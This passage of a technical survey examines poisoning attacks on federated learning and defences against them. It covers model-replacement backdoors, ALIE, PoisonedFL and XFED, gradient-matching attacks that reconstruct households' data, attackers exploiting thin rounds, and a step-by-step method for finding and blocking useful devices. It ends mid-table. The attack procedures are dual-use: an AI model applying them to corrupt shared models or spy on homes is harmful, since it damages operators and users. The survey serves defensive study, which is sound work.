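Suppose all 50 invited devices report and the server weights them equally. A malicious device wants the next model to be $w^*$, which contains a backdoor. If it sends the plain difference $w^* - w_t$, averaging shrinks that difference to a fiftieth. It therefore sends

$$\Delta_m = 50\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad w_{t+1} = w^* + \frac{1}{50} \sum_{k \neq m} \Delta_k.$$

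Late in training, the leftover sum from the 49 honest devices is small because their updates are small by then and partly cancel out, so the server has in effect replaced its model with the attacker's. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) introduced this attack under the name model replacement.

The general scaling factor is $n/\eta_s$, where $n$ is the number of updates averaged and $\eta_s$ is a multiplier that some servers apply to the average. A device usually has to estimate both. If only 45 devices report, an update scaled by 50 overshoots the target by 11%.

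Norm clipping removes the advantage of sending a huge update. The server picks a maximum length $\tau$ and shrinks any longer update to fit:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k\|_2}\right).$$

Suppose honest updates have a length of about 1, the server clips updates at $\tau = 1$, and $w^*$ is 2 away from the current model. If the attacker sends an update of length 100, the clipped update moves the average by only 0.02, or 1% of the way to $w^*$. Five malicious devices together would move it 5% of the way.

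Clipping limits an update's length but not its weight in the average, so the server should also cap or ignore the example counts that devices report. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting the size of each device's dataset was an effective defence against untargeted data poisoning, even without other protection.

Clipping also leaves the direction of an update unchanged, so a patient attacker can still plant a backdoor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, benchmarked 15 attacks against 17 defences. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, seven attacks that use false data, most of them backdoors, had a mean success rate of 77% against a plain average and 76% against norm clipping. Every device took part in every round, which helps a persistent attacker, and the clipping limit may have been loose. Some attackers also avoid clipping entirely by training their malicious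 model to stay within the limit.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a minority of bad updates cannot change much. With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the values it received for each weight and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each weight, but discards a fixed number from each end and averages the rest.

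Krum compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious, and gives each update a score:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|_2^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to update $i$. It then adopts the single update with the lowest score as the result of the round. A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several low-scoring updates.

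Zhang and colleagues list the condition $2f + 1 < n$ for the median and the trimmed mean, and $2f + 2 < n$ for Krum, where $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious. With 50 updates, the median and the trimmed mean tolerate 24 malicious ones and Krum tolerates 23, or just under half. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the theoretical limit for the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lower, at 25%.

In a small example of how the rules work, five devices each send a value for one weight. The four honest devices send 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6, which average 1.15. The fifth device is malicious and sends either −10 or 0.9.

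| Rule | Result if the attacker sends −10 | Result if the attacker sends 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1.08 | 1.10 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Krum with $f = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The −10 reverses the sign of the plain average, so the model would move the wrong way. The other rules ignore it. Krum scores each update by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. The update 1.0 scores $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$, while −10 scores about 238. However, if the attacker sends 0.9 instead, that update scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the lowest score, and Krum selects the malicious update.

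The trimmed mean and Krum also require the server to guess the number of malicious devices in advance. In the running example, a server might expect five and trim five values from each end. But about one round in 47 has ten or more malicious devices among those invited, and then at least five malicious values can remain after trimming. In a small enough round, malicious devices could outnumber honest ones.

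Krum also takes a lot of computation, because the server has to compare every pair of updates. Fifty updates make 1,225 pairs. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the largest production rounds at up to 5,000 devices, which would make about 12.5 million pairs.

### Small pushes that add up

The value 0.9 got past Krum because it lay inside the normal spread of honest values. Baruch and colleagues built an attack on this idea in 2019 and named it A Little Is Enough, or ALIE. The attacker uses honest updates, usually from the devices it controls, to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each weight $j$. Every malicious device then sends

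$$\mu_j - z\,\sigma_j, \qquad \text{with the largest } z \text{ for which} \qquad \Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}.$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations. The formula comes from counting the values needed to control the median. With 50 values, the attacker needs 26 at or beyond the malicious value. Five malicious devices supply five, so 21 of the 45 honest values must lie even further out. This limits the malicious value to $z = 0.08$, very close to the mean. The limit rises to 0.25 with ten malicious devices and 0.84 with 20.

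ALIE is therefore a weak attack at the 10% share in the running example, though test results vary widely. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, averaged over all the defences, it cut accuracy on MNIST from 95% to 58%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell only from 71% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this small drop to the small values of $z$ that the formula gives.

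A small malicious change to the shared model does more damage if the attacker repeats it in the same direction across rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (Xie, Fang and Gong, 2024) reports that earlier attacks largely cancelled their own effects. In one test, more than 35% of the entries in the malicious updates changed sign from one round to the next, so the attack raised a weight in one round and lowered it in another.

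The clipping example shows how much this matters. Five malicious devices moved the model by 0.1 per round. If the direction never changes, 2,500 rounds of this add up to 250. If each round's direction is random, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is only about 5. (Both figures ignore the honest devices, which pull the model back.)

Xie and colleagues' attack, PoisonedFL, needs no particular harmful direction, because a model that moves far enough in any random direction ends up guessing. It works as follows:

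1. Before training, the attacker randomly picks a plus or minus sign for every weight and never changes it.
2. In each round, the attacker subtracts the previous shared model from the current one to see how the model moved. From this it estimates which weights the honest devices are changing most, and gives the malicious update a similar pattern of sizes.
3. The attacker sets the length of the malicious update in proportion to the model's last move, starting at eight times that length.
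4. The attacker checks whether the model has moved in the chosen direction over the past 50 rounds. If the signs agree no more often than chance, the server is probably filtering out the malicious updates, so the attacker shortens them by 30%.

The check in step 4 is very sensitive. For a model with 1.4 million weights, such as the Gboard model, agreement on 50.1% of the signs is enough to rule out chance at the 1% level. The attacker does not need honest devices' data or knowledge of the server's defence.

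Xie and colleagues simulated 1,200 honest devices and 240 fake ones, with a random 10% taking part in each round. These are the error rates on MNIST, where random guessing gives 90%:

| Defence | No attack | ALIE | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 2.5% | 90.3% |
| Median | 4.7% | 4.3% | 86.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 2.8% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.3% | 75.3% |

Xie and colleagues built a detector for devices whose updates keep the same signs in every round. They then evaded it by flipping a small random part of the signs each round, which hardly weakened the attack.

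### Attackers that never communicate

PoisonedFL assumes that one attacker runs all the fake devices. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes the need for coordination. In its scenario, malware infects many devices, and each then acts without contacting the others or a central controller.

Each infected device trains honestly to obtain a result $\phi$, and then shifts it by a distance $\mu$ in the opposite direction:

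$$\phi_m = \phi - \mu \, \frac{\phi}{\|\phi\|_2}.$$

The device can't see other devices' updates, so it calculates $\mu$ from the shared models it has received, assuming that the distance between successive models roughly matches the normal spread of honest updates. For each weight, it takes the median of past changes and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. $\mu$ is the length of the resulting vector.

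With 20% of devices malicious, XFED cut accuracy on MNIST by 81 percentage points under a plain average. The older robust rules limited the loss to 12 points with the median, 12.5 with Multi-Krum and 15 with the trimmed mean. Accuracy fell by 79 points with FLAME, a newer defence that groups updates by direction. The attack still broke FLAME and four other newer defences when only 5% of devices were malicious. Mouri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a simulation of 50,000 devices, with 500 in each round.

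Mouri and colleagues also tested PoisonedFL and found it far less harmful than Xie and colleagues had. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it lowered accuracy by 21 points under the median and only 4 under Multi-Krum, compared with 67 and 62 in the original tests. The length of training may explain much of the gap. Mouri and colleagues trained for 250 rounds on these pictures, whereas Xie and colleagues' demonstration on digits ran for about 2,500. The attack's effect accumulates slowly, and home devices that keep training for months would give it time to build up.

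### Honest homes that look like attackers

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all give little weight to updates far from the others, and in home networks many of those updates come from honest devices. In the five-device example, the update of 1.6 came from an honest device, perhaps a camera on an unusual street, but none of the three rules used it.

Taking the median of the updates reduces accuracy most on rare classes. Suppose only 10 of the 50 homes in a round have a dog, and some weights matter only for recognising dogs. The other 40 homes' updates barely change those weights, so the median change is close to zero. The model may never learn to recognise dogs, even without an attack.

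Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the accuracy of rules for combining devices' updates on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 devices and uneven data. A plain average, norm clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6%, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%. Krum reached only 46.9% because it keeps just one device's update per round.

Under attack, uneven data weakens every rule. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, these were the average accuracies on MNIST across eight model-poisoning attacks, with one local step per round:

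| Rule | Even data | Uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71% | 47% |
| Norm clipping | 83% | 62% |
| Median | 92% | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% |

On uneven data, the trimmed mean and Krum did slightly worse than no defence. FLTrust did best in the benchmark, with accuracy falling only from 95% to 88%. It weights each update by its similarity to one that the server computes from its own clean data.

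Differences between homes also make malicious updates harder to detect. In the Min-Max attack, the attacker keeps the malicious update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. This limit allows a larger malicious change when the homes differ more. In the Mimic attack, malicious devices copy one honest device's update, so that home is counted several times. Testing the contents of the copied update can't show that it is malicious, because the update is genuine.

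Grouping similar updates does not solve the problem either. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that honest updates can be scattered while malicious ones form a tight cluster, which a server may mistake for the honest majority. Malicious devices can also behave honestly in some rounds to earn trust. *EnCAgg* proposes using a few devices that the server knows to be honest as reference points. An operator could run these devices itself, but they would not represent every kind of home.

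### How many devices an attacker could control

Most of the attacks above involve 5% to 20% of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that such shares are unrealistic for large systems. Earlier research on untargeted poisoning typically simulated 50 to 100 devices, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. Drawing on surveys and discussions among specialists, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at 0.1% of devices for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device.

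At these shares, even a plain average did fairly well:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning. The results for robust aggregation rules are more consistent. With norm clipping, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, attacks at these shares reduce accuracy by no more than about one point. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices malicious, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with norm clipping and did not fall with the other two. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that norm clipping, which takes little computation,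 protects production systems well enough against untargeted attacks.

Random selection explains much of this. If 0.01% of devices are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, a malicious device takes part about once in 200 rounds. However, the results for plain averaging look better than they should because Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the model's best accuracy in any round. A model that did well for 150 rounds and then collapsed would still get a good score, and they acknowledge that a single extreme update can ruin a model trained by plain averaging. The study did not test backdoors. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard.

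The cost argument is also weaker for small systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could buy physical devices for about $25 each. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, while the 100 malicious devices in the running example would cost $2,500, plus the work of breaking into them. An attacker might not need to buy any devices, because a security flaw in one popular camera could expose every home that has one. The malicious share could then be as large as that camera's share of the network.

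Researchers who proposed later attacks dispute the cost estimate. Xie and colleagues point out that an attacker can use emulators to imitate many phones on one laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the operator blocks fake devices, so the disagreement is about how well checks such as Android's attestation work. Mouri and colleagues rely on malware instead, and cite the Android malware families Triada and Joker as precedents. They reject the view that plain averaging is safe enough in practice. They recommend Multi-Krum for servers that have no clean data of their own, provided fewer than 20% of devices are malicious.

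Both papers started at 1% malicious devices, above the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic. The finding that very small shares do little untargeted harm in very large systems therefore still stands. But PoisonedFL showed that norm clipping and the older robust rules are not safe when the attacker controls a sizeable minority of devices. In a network of 1,000 homes, 0.1% is a single device, so an attacker with a modest budget could easily exceed the range in which those rules have worked.

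### Poisoning the model to reconstruct other homes' data

A malicious device can also use poisoning to spy on other households. It never sees their individual updates, but it can work out the combined update by comparing two successive versions of the shared model. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, designed an attack that makes this combined update more revealing:

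1. The device takes part in two consecutive rounds and estimates the combined gradient from the two shared models.
2. It runs gradient matching on that combined gradient, with a pretrained image model to keep the guesses realistic. Since it does not know how the server combines updates, it tries several possibilities, including an average, a median and Krum.
3. It sends back a poisoned update, such as its own gradient with every sign reversed. This slows training, and poorly trained models leak more about their data.

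Yue and colleagues simulated ten devices with uneven data, each taking five local steps in batches of 100 images. With no defence, reversing the signs cut accuracy on MNIST from 81% to 48%. Of the poisoning methods they tried, it also tended to give the most accurate reconstructions.

Some defences made the leak worse. Robust rules often slow training and may discard honest updates, which leaves fewer homes mixed into the result. Even when the malicious device only observed and sent honest updates, robust rules lowered accuracy on MNIST from 82% to between 59% and 75%, and the reconstructions improved. Krum is particularly weak because it adopts one device's update as the result of the round, so anyone who compares the shared model before and after the round obtains a single household's update.

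Devices can add random noise to their updates for privacy. During the first 20 rounds, more noise made reconstruction easier because it held back training, but later, strong noise hid the data better. In the worst combinations, defences improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence. Other combinations made reconstruction harder, such as using the median when the attacker reversed signs on Fashion-MNIST.

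The reconstructions were still crude. When Yue and colleagues compared ways of setting the model's starting weights, the lowest average pixel errors after ten rounds were 0.25 on MNIST and 0.32 on Fashion-MNIST. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image would score about 0.31 and 0.35, so the attack did only modestly better by this measure. Some of the published examples do show recognisable shapes. Reconstructing images from the combined update of 45 homes should be harder than from that of ten.

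A single device in the running example would also rarely get two consecutive models, because the server invites it only about once every 20 rounds. An attacker with 100 devices would have at least one in almost every round and could collect nearly every version of the model. Encrypting the uploads would not stop this, because the attacker uses the model the server sends to every participant.

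## What happens when honest devices go missing

With 50 updates, the median and the trimmed mean can tolerate 24 malicious ones, but these rules combine only the updates that arrive in a given round. Suppose the server invites five malicious devices and 45 honest ones, and 40 of the honest ones drop off the Wi-Fi. Half of the ten updates that arrive are then malicious, and the guarantee no longer holds, even though only 100 of the 1,000 devices in the running example are malicious.

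### The chance that attackers fill half a round

Assume for now that malicious and honest devices are equally likely to report. A reporting set of $k$ devices is then a random draw from $N$ devices, $f$ of them malicious. The number of malicious devices in the draw, $X$, follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = i) = \frac{\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}}{\binom{N}{k}}.$$

The numerator is the number of reporting sets that contain exactly $i$ malicious devices, and the denominator is the number of all possible reporting sets of the same size. With ten reports in the running example, the chance of exactly five malicious devices is 0.139%. Adding the chances of six to ten gives a 0.152% chance that at least half of the reporting devices are malicious.

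When the reporting set is small compared with the population, a binomial formula comes close and is easier to work with. Writing $q = f/N$ for the malicious share of the population,

$$P\!\left(X \ge \tfrac{k}{2}\right) \approx \sum_{i=\lceil k/2 \rceil}^{k} \binom{k}{i} q^i (1-q)^{k-i}.$$

This approximation treats each report as an independent draw with a 10% chance of being malicious. It overstates the risk here because each malicious device already in the round leaves fewer outside it. *Giskard* (2026), which presents a protocol for private and robust aggregation, similarly uses a classical result by Hoeffding that standard upper bounds on the binomial's tail also hold for the hypergeometric.

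| Reports in the round | At least half malicious, exact | Binomial approximation | At least one such round in 1,000, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 in 100 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 11 billion |
| 20 | 5 in a million | 7 in a million | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 0.16% | 78% |

The last column is $1 - (1 - P)^{1000}$, where $P$ is the exact risk per round. With the binomial approximation, the 78% would be 80%. The formula assumes that all 1,000 rounds are the same size, which is pessimistic for the ten-report case. If only one round in 100 had only ten reports, the chance of at least one round with a malicious half would be about 1.5%.

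With ten reports, Krum tolerates at most three malicious updates, and about one round in 81 contains four or more. A trimmed mean with a fixed setting does even worse, because a server that always discards five values from each end has no values left to average when ten devices report.

Ordinary dropout does not produce rounds like these. With 50 invitations and 10% dropout, about 45 devices report, and if devices dropped out independently the server would practically never see 20 or fewer. Thin rounds happen when many homes disappear together, as in the 39-minute outage in the Liverpool student building, or at hours when most devices are busy or off. (An attacker can also disconnect honest devices on purpose, which the next section covers.)

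### Attackers who always turn up

The equal-attendance assumption is generous to the defender. An attacker can keep devices plugged in, wired to a fast line and idle all day, while honest households cannot be expected to. If malicious devices report with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, the expected malicious share of the reports is approximately

$$\frac{f p_B}{f p_B + (N-f)\, p_H}.$$

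Suppose 10% of the devices that join each round are malicious, and that malicious devices finish 90% of the rounds they join while honest devices finish 45%. The malicious share of reports then rises from 10% to $90/(90+405)$, or 18.2%. By the binomial formula, the risk that malicious devices send at least half the reports in a ten-report round rises from 0.16% to 2.2%.

Larger rounds are still safer than smaller ones, but their risk increases by a larger factor when honest devices go missing. With these attendance rates, 50 invitations bring in about 25 reports. The chance that most of 25 reports are malicious is about 1 in 6 million at a 10% malicious share and about 1 in 7,000 at 18.2%.

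*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker can exploit the absence of honest devices. Gboard's charging and Wi-Fi rules kept many honest phones out of training during the day, and an attacker could make devices available at exactly those times. The researchers simulated 50 devices with evenly distributed data, five of them malicious in the standard setting. The server took a plain average of five updates each round. The malicious devices flipped labels, for example from dog to cat, and the researchers measured recall, the share of pictures in the attacked class that the model still labelled correctly.

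When the poisoning stopped after 75 of the 200 rounds, the model recovered, although a few runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When the poisoning started at round 75, the damage depended mostly on which devices took part at the end. If at least one malicious device had joined the final round, recall was on average 12 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 photographs and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures than if none had.

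Tolpegin and colleagues then raised malicious devices' chance of filling each place in late rounds to between 60% and 90%. Recall losses exceeded 20% when at least a tenth of all devices were malicious. With fewer malicious devices, the higher chance made little difference because there were too few to fill the places. Recall could fall by 40% or more from one round to the next when three or four extra malicious devices joined, and it recovered by similar amounts when they left.

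These results come from plain averaging in very small rounds, so they are weak evidence of how a median would have performed. But they suggest that an operator should not automatically release the model from the last round.

### A broken guarantee and a broken model

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) is the most direct study of rounds with missing devices. Maric and Abbas focus on satellite links, which cut out for longer and more predictably than home Wi-Fi, but the arithmetic is the same. They call a round exposed when the malicious share of the reports reaches the limit that the server's aggregation rule can tolerate.

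An exposed round has lost its guarantee, but the model may still be fine. If five of ten reports are malicious and all give a value just below the honest ones, the median barely moves. If those five all give one million, a median that averages the two middle values lands near 500,000. The outcome depends on what the attackers send, how far apart the honest updates are and the state of the model. A round that keeps its guarantee can still harm the model, since the small repeated pushes in the previous section did their damage in rounds where attackers were a clear minority.

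As participation falls, the risk can fall as well as rise. Maric and Abbas simulated 200 devices, 15% of them malicious, with a limit of one third on the malicious share of reports. A lone report comes from a malicious device 15% of the time. With three reports, one malicious device is enough to reach the limit, and the risk is 39%. With four reports, two malicious devices are needed, and the risk drops to 11%. Averaged over the round sizes that occur, their formula gives a risk of 21% when each device has a 2% chance of taking part and about 24% when that chance is 1%. At still lower chances, the risk falls back towards 15% because most rounds shrink to a single report.

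They also trained a simple model using the median for 300 rounds while the malicious devices reversed the signs of their updates. At 30% participation, the squared error in the model's weights fell below 0.001. At 3%, it kept fluctuating around 0.01. (The paper puts the risk per round at 21% in this setting, but its own formula gives about 16%.) Part of the gap in error probably comes from random noise rather than the attack. Six reports carry much more noise than 60, so the error would have been higher at 3% participation even if every device had been honest.

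### Waiting for enough reports

The simplest fix is to require a minimum number of reports in each round, as Google's server already does. Maric and Abbas required eight in the 3% setting. The error then fell smoothly but slowly, because only about a quarter of the rounds reached that minimum.

They instead kept the updates from thin rounds in a buffer until eight had arrived, which recovered most of the lost speed and avoided the late jumps in error. A later section covers the complications that arise if the model changes while updates wait. A server would also need to count each device only once per buffer, or an attacker who joined rounds often could fill it alone.

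Maric and Abbas say that the minimum eliminated the poisoning events, a stronger claim than their formula supports. With exactly eight reports and 15% of devices malicious, there is still about a 10% chance that at least a third of the reports are malicious.

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large a minimum should be. They wanted a high probability that malicious devices stay below half in every one of $T$ rounds. If the operator accepts a total failure chance of $\varepsilon$, a sufficient number of reports is

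$$k_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\varepsilon)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = -\tfrac{1}{2} \ln\bigl(4q(1-q)\bigr).$$

$D$ measures how far the malicious share $q$ is from one half, and it shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches one half. For 1,000 rounds, a 1% failure chance and 10% malicious devices, the formula gives 28 reports. Ten times as many rounds raise that only to 32, because the formula depends on $T$ through a logarithm. Better attendance by attackers increases the number much more. It raises the malicious share to 18.2%, so the server needs 52 reports and, at the attendance rates above, would have to invite about 105 devices.

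The formula is conservative. By the exact calculation, 20 reports are enough to keep the chance of failure over 1,000 rounds at 0.5%. There is still a threshold in practice, though. Allouah and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters for 500 rounds with 150 devices, 30 of them malicious. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 devices per round, even with a strong robust rule.

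Convergence requires at least that attackers stay below half. The server must also set the number of malicious updates its aggregation rule should withstand, and a safe setting is well above the average number it receives. With 50 reports, Allouah and colleagues' condition requires planning for 18 malicious updates, although the server will usually get five. A trimmed mean that discards 18 values from each end keeps only 14 of the 50.

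Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, put a price on this margin. If the server plans for $\hat f$ malicious updates and $f$ of the $n$ updates are actually malicious, the best possible worst-case error grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}.$$

With 50 updates, five of them malicious, the error is 0.125 when planning for exactly five and 0.67 when planning for 18, over five times as much. Planning for too few is worse because the error then has no limit. These are worst cases over all possible updates, so a real model may lose less accuracy than the ratio suggests.

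More reports per round allow a tighter guess. Allouah and colleagues derive a second threshold, beyond which extra reports add little protection. In the running example, that threshold is 389 reports, more than a third of all the homes. At the availability rates that Garg and colleagues recorded, many networks could not supply that many at once.

Allouah and colleagues found that more local steps can also reduce the harm, without adding devices. With a suitably small learning rate, the extra steps made the model more accurate under the stronger attacks, because each honest update averages out more of its own noise. More local steps also hinder gradient matching, but they mean more work for slow home devices.

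### Limiting the damage of a bad round

A server can instead limit the damage attackers can do in the rounds they control. *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) presents a method whose guarantee holds even if every device in some rounds is malicious.

The server keeps a running estimate $g_t$ of the overall gradient. In most rounds, each invited device computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, and sends the difference. The server clips every difference to a maximum length, combines them with a robust rule (written Agg) and adds the result to its estimate:

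$$g_{t+1} = g_t + \mathrm{Agg}\Bigl(\bigl\{\mathrm{clip}_{\lambda}\bigl(\nabla \ell_i(w_{t+1}) - \nabla \ell_i(w_t)\bigr)\bigr\}_{i \in R_t}\Bigr), \qquad \lambda \propto \|w_{t+1} - w_t\|.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on device $i$'s data. The limit $\lambda$ depends on how far the model has just moved. If the loss is smooth, a small move changes an honest device's gradient only a little, and that change usually stays within the limit. A malicious majority can push the estimate only as far as the limit allows, and the limit shrinks as the model converges. Norm clipping with a fixed limit allows the same push late in training as at the start.

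Malinovsky and colleagues invented an attack called shift-back, in which the malicious devices behave honestly until they hold a majority in a round, then all send an update that returns the model to its starting point. With 15 honest and five malicious devices, and four taking part in each round, the malicious devices hold a majority about once in 31 rounds. This kept the model near its starting point when the server used a median-based rule without clipping, but training converged when clipping was added. In a further test on handwritten digits with uneven data, none of the robust rules tested withstood shift-back without clipping.

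The method needs an occasional large round to correct errors that build up in the estimate. In those rounds, devices send full gradients, computed over all their data, and the group must be large enough that attackers make up less than half of it. In the running example, that means more than 200 reports, since all 100 malicious devices could take part. A device returning after an absence also needs two versions of the model, or enough information to compute both, which adds to its download.

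The theory also requires smaller training steps than full participation would. Allouah and colleagues object that if the large rounds are rare, attackers can cause a large error on uneven data. The proof assumes that the server samples devices uniformly, but participation in homes is rarely uniform. Malinovsky and colleagues leave other participation patterns to future work.

### Remembering the devices that are absent

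Another repair fills the empty places with what the absent devices sent earlier. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, propose an algorithm called DeMoA in which the server stores one vector for every device. The vector is the device's momentum, a running blend of its past gradients that smooths out noise. In each round, device $i$ takes part with probability $p$, and its momentum becomes

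$$m_i^t = \begin{cases} (1 - \alpha p)\, m_i^{t-1} + \alpha\, \nabla \ell_i(w_{t-1}) & \text{if the device takes part,} \\ (1 - \alpha p)\, m_i^{t-1} & \text{if it does not,} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the newest gradient, which the device computes on a batch of its data. The server applies its robust rule to all the stored vectors, fresh and old. In the running example it would always combine 1,000 vectors, 100 of them from malicious devices, however few devices report. An old vector fades a little each round, so a device that has been away for a long time counts for less.

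Otsuka and colleagues tested DeMoA with 25 devices, five of them malicious. On CIFAR-10 photographs, each device had a 10% chance of taking part in a round, so the server received 2.5 reports per round on average. At that rate, malicious devices outnumber honest ones in about one of every 13 rounds. Federated averaging, with or without momentum, collapsed during the first pass through the data even though the server used a robust rule. DeMoA trained stably and reached the highest accuracy in most settings, across five attacks and on both even and uneven data.

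It was also more accurate than a momentum version of Malinovsky and colleagues' method, which sometimes failed on uneven data. Without any attackers, that method had the lowest accuracy of the four that Otsuka and colleagues compared. They attributed this to bias from clipping. Malinovsky and colleagues found no such loss in their own tests, but those used smaller problems.

The proof covers much less than the experiments. It assumes that every device takes part in the first round, and it limits the share of malicious devices. With Otsuka and colleagues' example constants, that limit is about 0.2% at 10% participation, while 20% of devices were malicious in the tests. DeMoA did badly with some robust rules, and nobody has yet tested it against an attack designed to exploit the stored vectors, which Otsuka and colleagues leave for future work.

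How well the idea suits a home network depends mostly on how often devices come back. For 1,000 homes and a model the size of Gboard's, the vectors take up a manageable 5.6 gigabytes. The server invites each device about once every 20 rounds, so most stored vectors are based on a fairly recent model. Even if every malicious device reported and 30% of the honest homes never did, roughly as in Yang and colleagues' simulations, attackers would own only about 14% of the stored vectors.

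With a million devices, the vectors would fill 5.6 terabytes, and at 50 invitations per round a device would wait 20,000 rounds for its next turn. The fading does not help, because it slows as participation falls. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a vector keeps about 40% of its size by the time its device is due back, whether that takes 20 rounds or 20,000. Most training runs would end before most devices had reported once, leaving most vectors at zero. The median would then also be zero, so the model would not move. Allouah and colleagues had already warned that reusing earlier gradients is impractical when the server picks each device only a few times.

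DeMoA also lets a curious server recover the plain gradient of a single step from a device. The server has the device's previous momentum, so it can subtract the faded part of that momentum from the new one and divide by $\alpha$. The method does not work with secure aggregation because the server must store a separate vector for every household.

In *FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026), the server stores only how each device last changed the model's normalisation layers, which are a tiny part of a language model. It takes the median of these signatures over all the devices it has seen and measures how far each new update's signature is from that median. If the updates in a round fall into two groups, the server discards the group further from the median. With 200 devices, 40% of which trained on false text, language models had lower perplexity under this defence than under any of six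 others.

The signatures help the server judge the updates that arrive, but they can't replace missing updates. A round of only malicious devices might look like one consistent group and pass. Li and colleagues also assume that every device keeps a permanent identity, that attackers cannot create fake identities, and that attackers do not imitate honest signatures. The first assumption is realistic for 1,000 registered cameras, but the second depends on how well the operator can block emulated devices.

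## Choosing which devices take part, and attackers who cut devices off

Home devices miss rounds for ordinary reasons, but attackers and operators can also influence which devices take part. An attacker on the network path can block the homes whose data would help the model most. The server can favour devices that seem likely to improve the model quickly, which gives an attacker who controls a device a reason to misreport how useful it would be. A malicious server can also use its invitations to single out one household.

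### Finding the devices to cut off

Severi and colleagues designed an attack on a single class of input, such as parcels in the doorbell-camera example. Often only some devices have examples of a class. If an attacker finds those devices and blocks their updates, the model learns the class badly or not at all.

Besides watching the encrypted traffic and enrolling a device to receive the shared model, the attacker needs a set $D^*$ of examples of the target class. The attack works as follows:

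1. In each round $t$, the attacker records which devices took part.
2. The attacker measures how much the model improved on the target class: $L_t = \ell(w_t; D^*) - \ell(w_{t+1}; D^*)$.
3. Every device in the round gets $L_t$ as its mark for that round.
4. A device's score is its average mark over all the rounds it joined.
5. After enough rounds, the attacker starts blocking the devices with the highest scores, and keeps updating the scores as training continues.

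For example, suppose cameras A and B both join a round in which the loss on parcels falls by 0.3. Both get credit for the fall. Camera A then joins rounds with falls of 0.2 and 0.25, while B joins one with a rise of 0.1 and one with no change. A's average score is now 0.25 and B's is 0.07, so the attacker blocks A.

Severi and colleagues simulated 100 devices for handwritten digits and 60 each for clothing pictures and a text dataset called DBPedia, with 10 devices taking part in each round. In the main tests, 15 devices held the target class, which made up at least half of their data. After the attacker had watched encrypted traffic for 30 rounds, its 15 top-scoring devices included on average 10 that held the target class for text, 9 for clothing and about 5 for digits. Random guessing would have found about four of the 15 among 60 devices and about two among 100. Severi and colleagues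 suggest that on harder tasks the model loses some accuracy on a class in rounds without it, which makes the devices that hold it easier to spot.

The attacker then began blocking devices. These are the accuracies on the target class at the end of training, with encrypted traffic and no poisoning:

| Dataset | No devices blocked | 5 targeted | 10 targeted | 15 targeted | 15 at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
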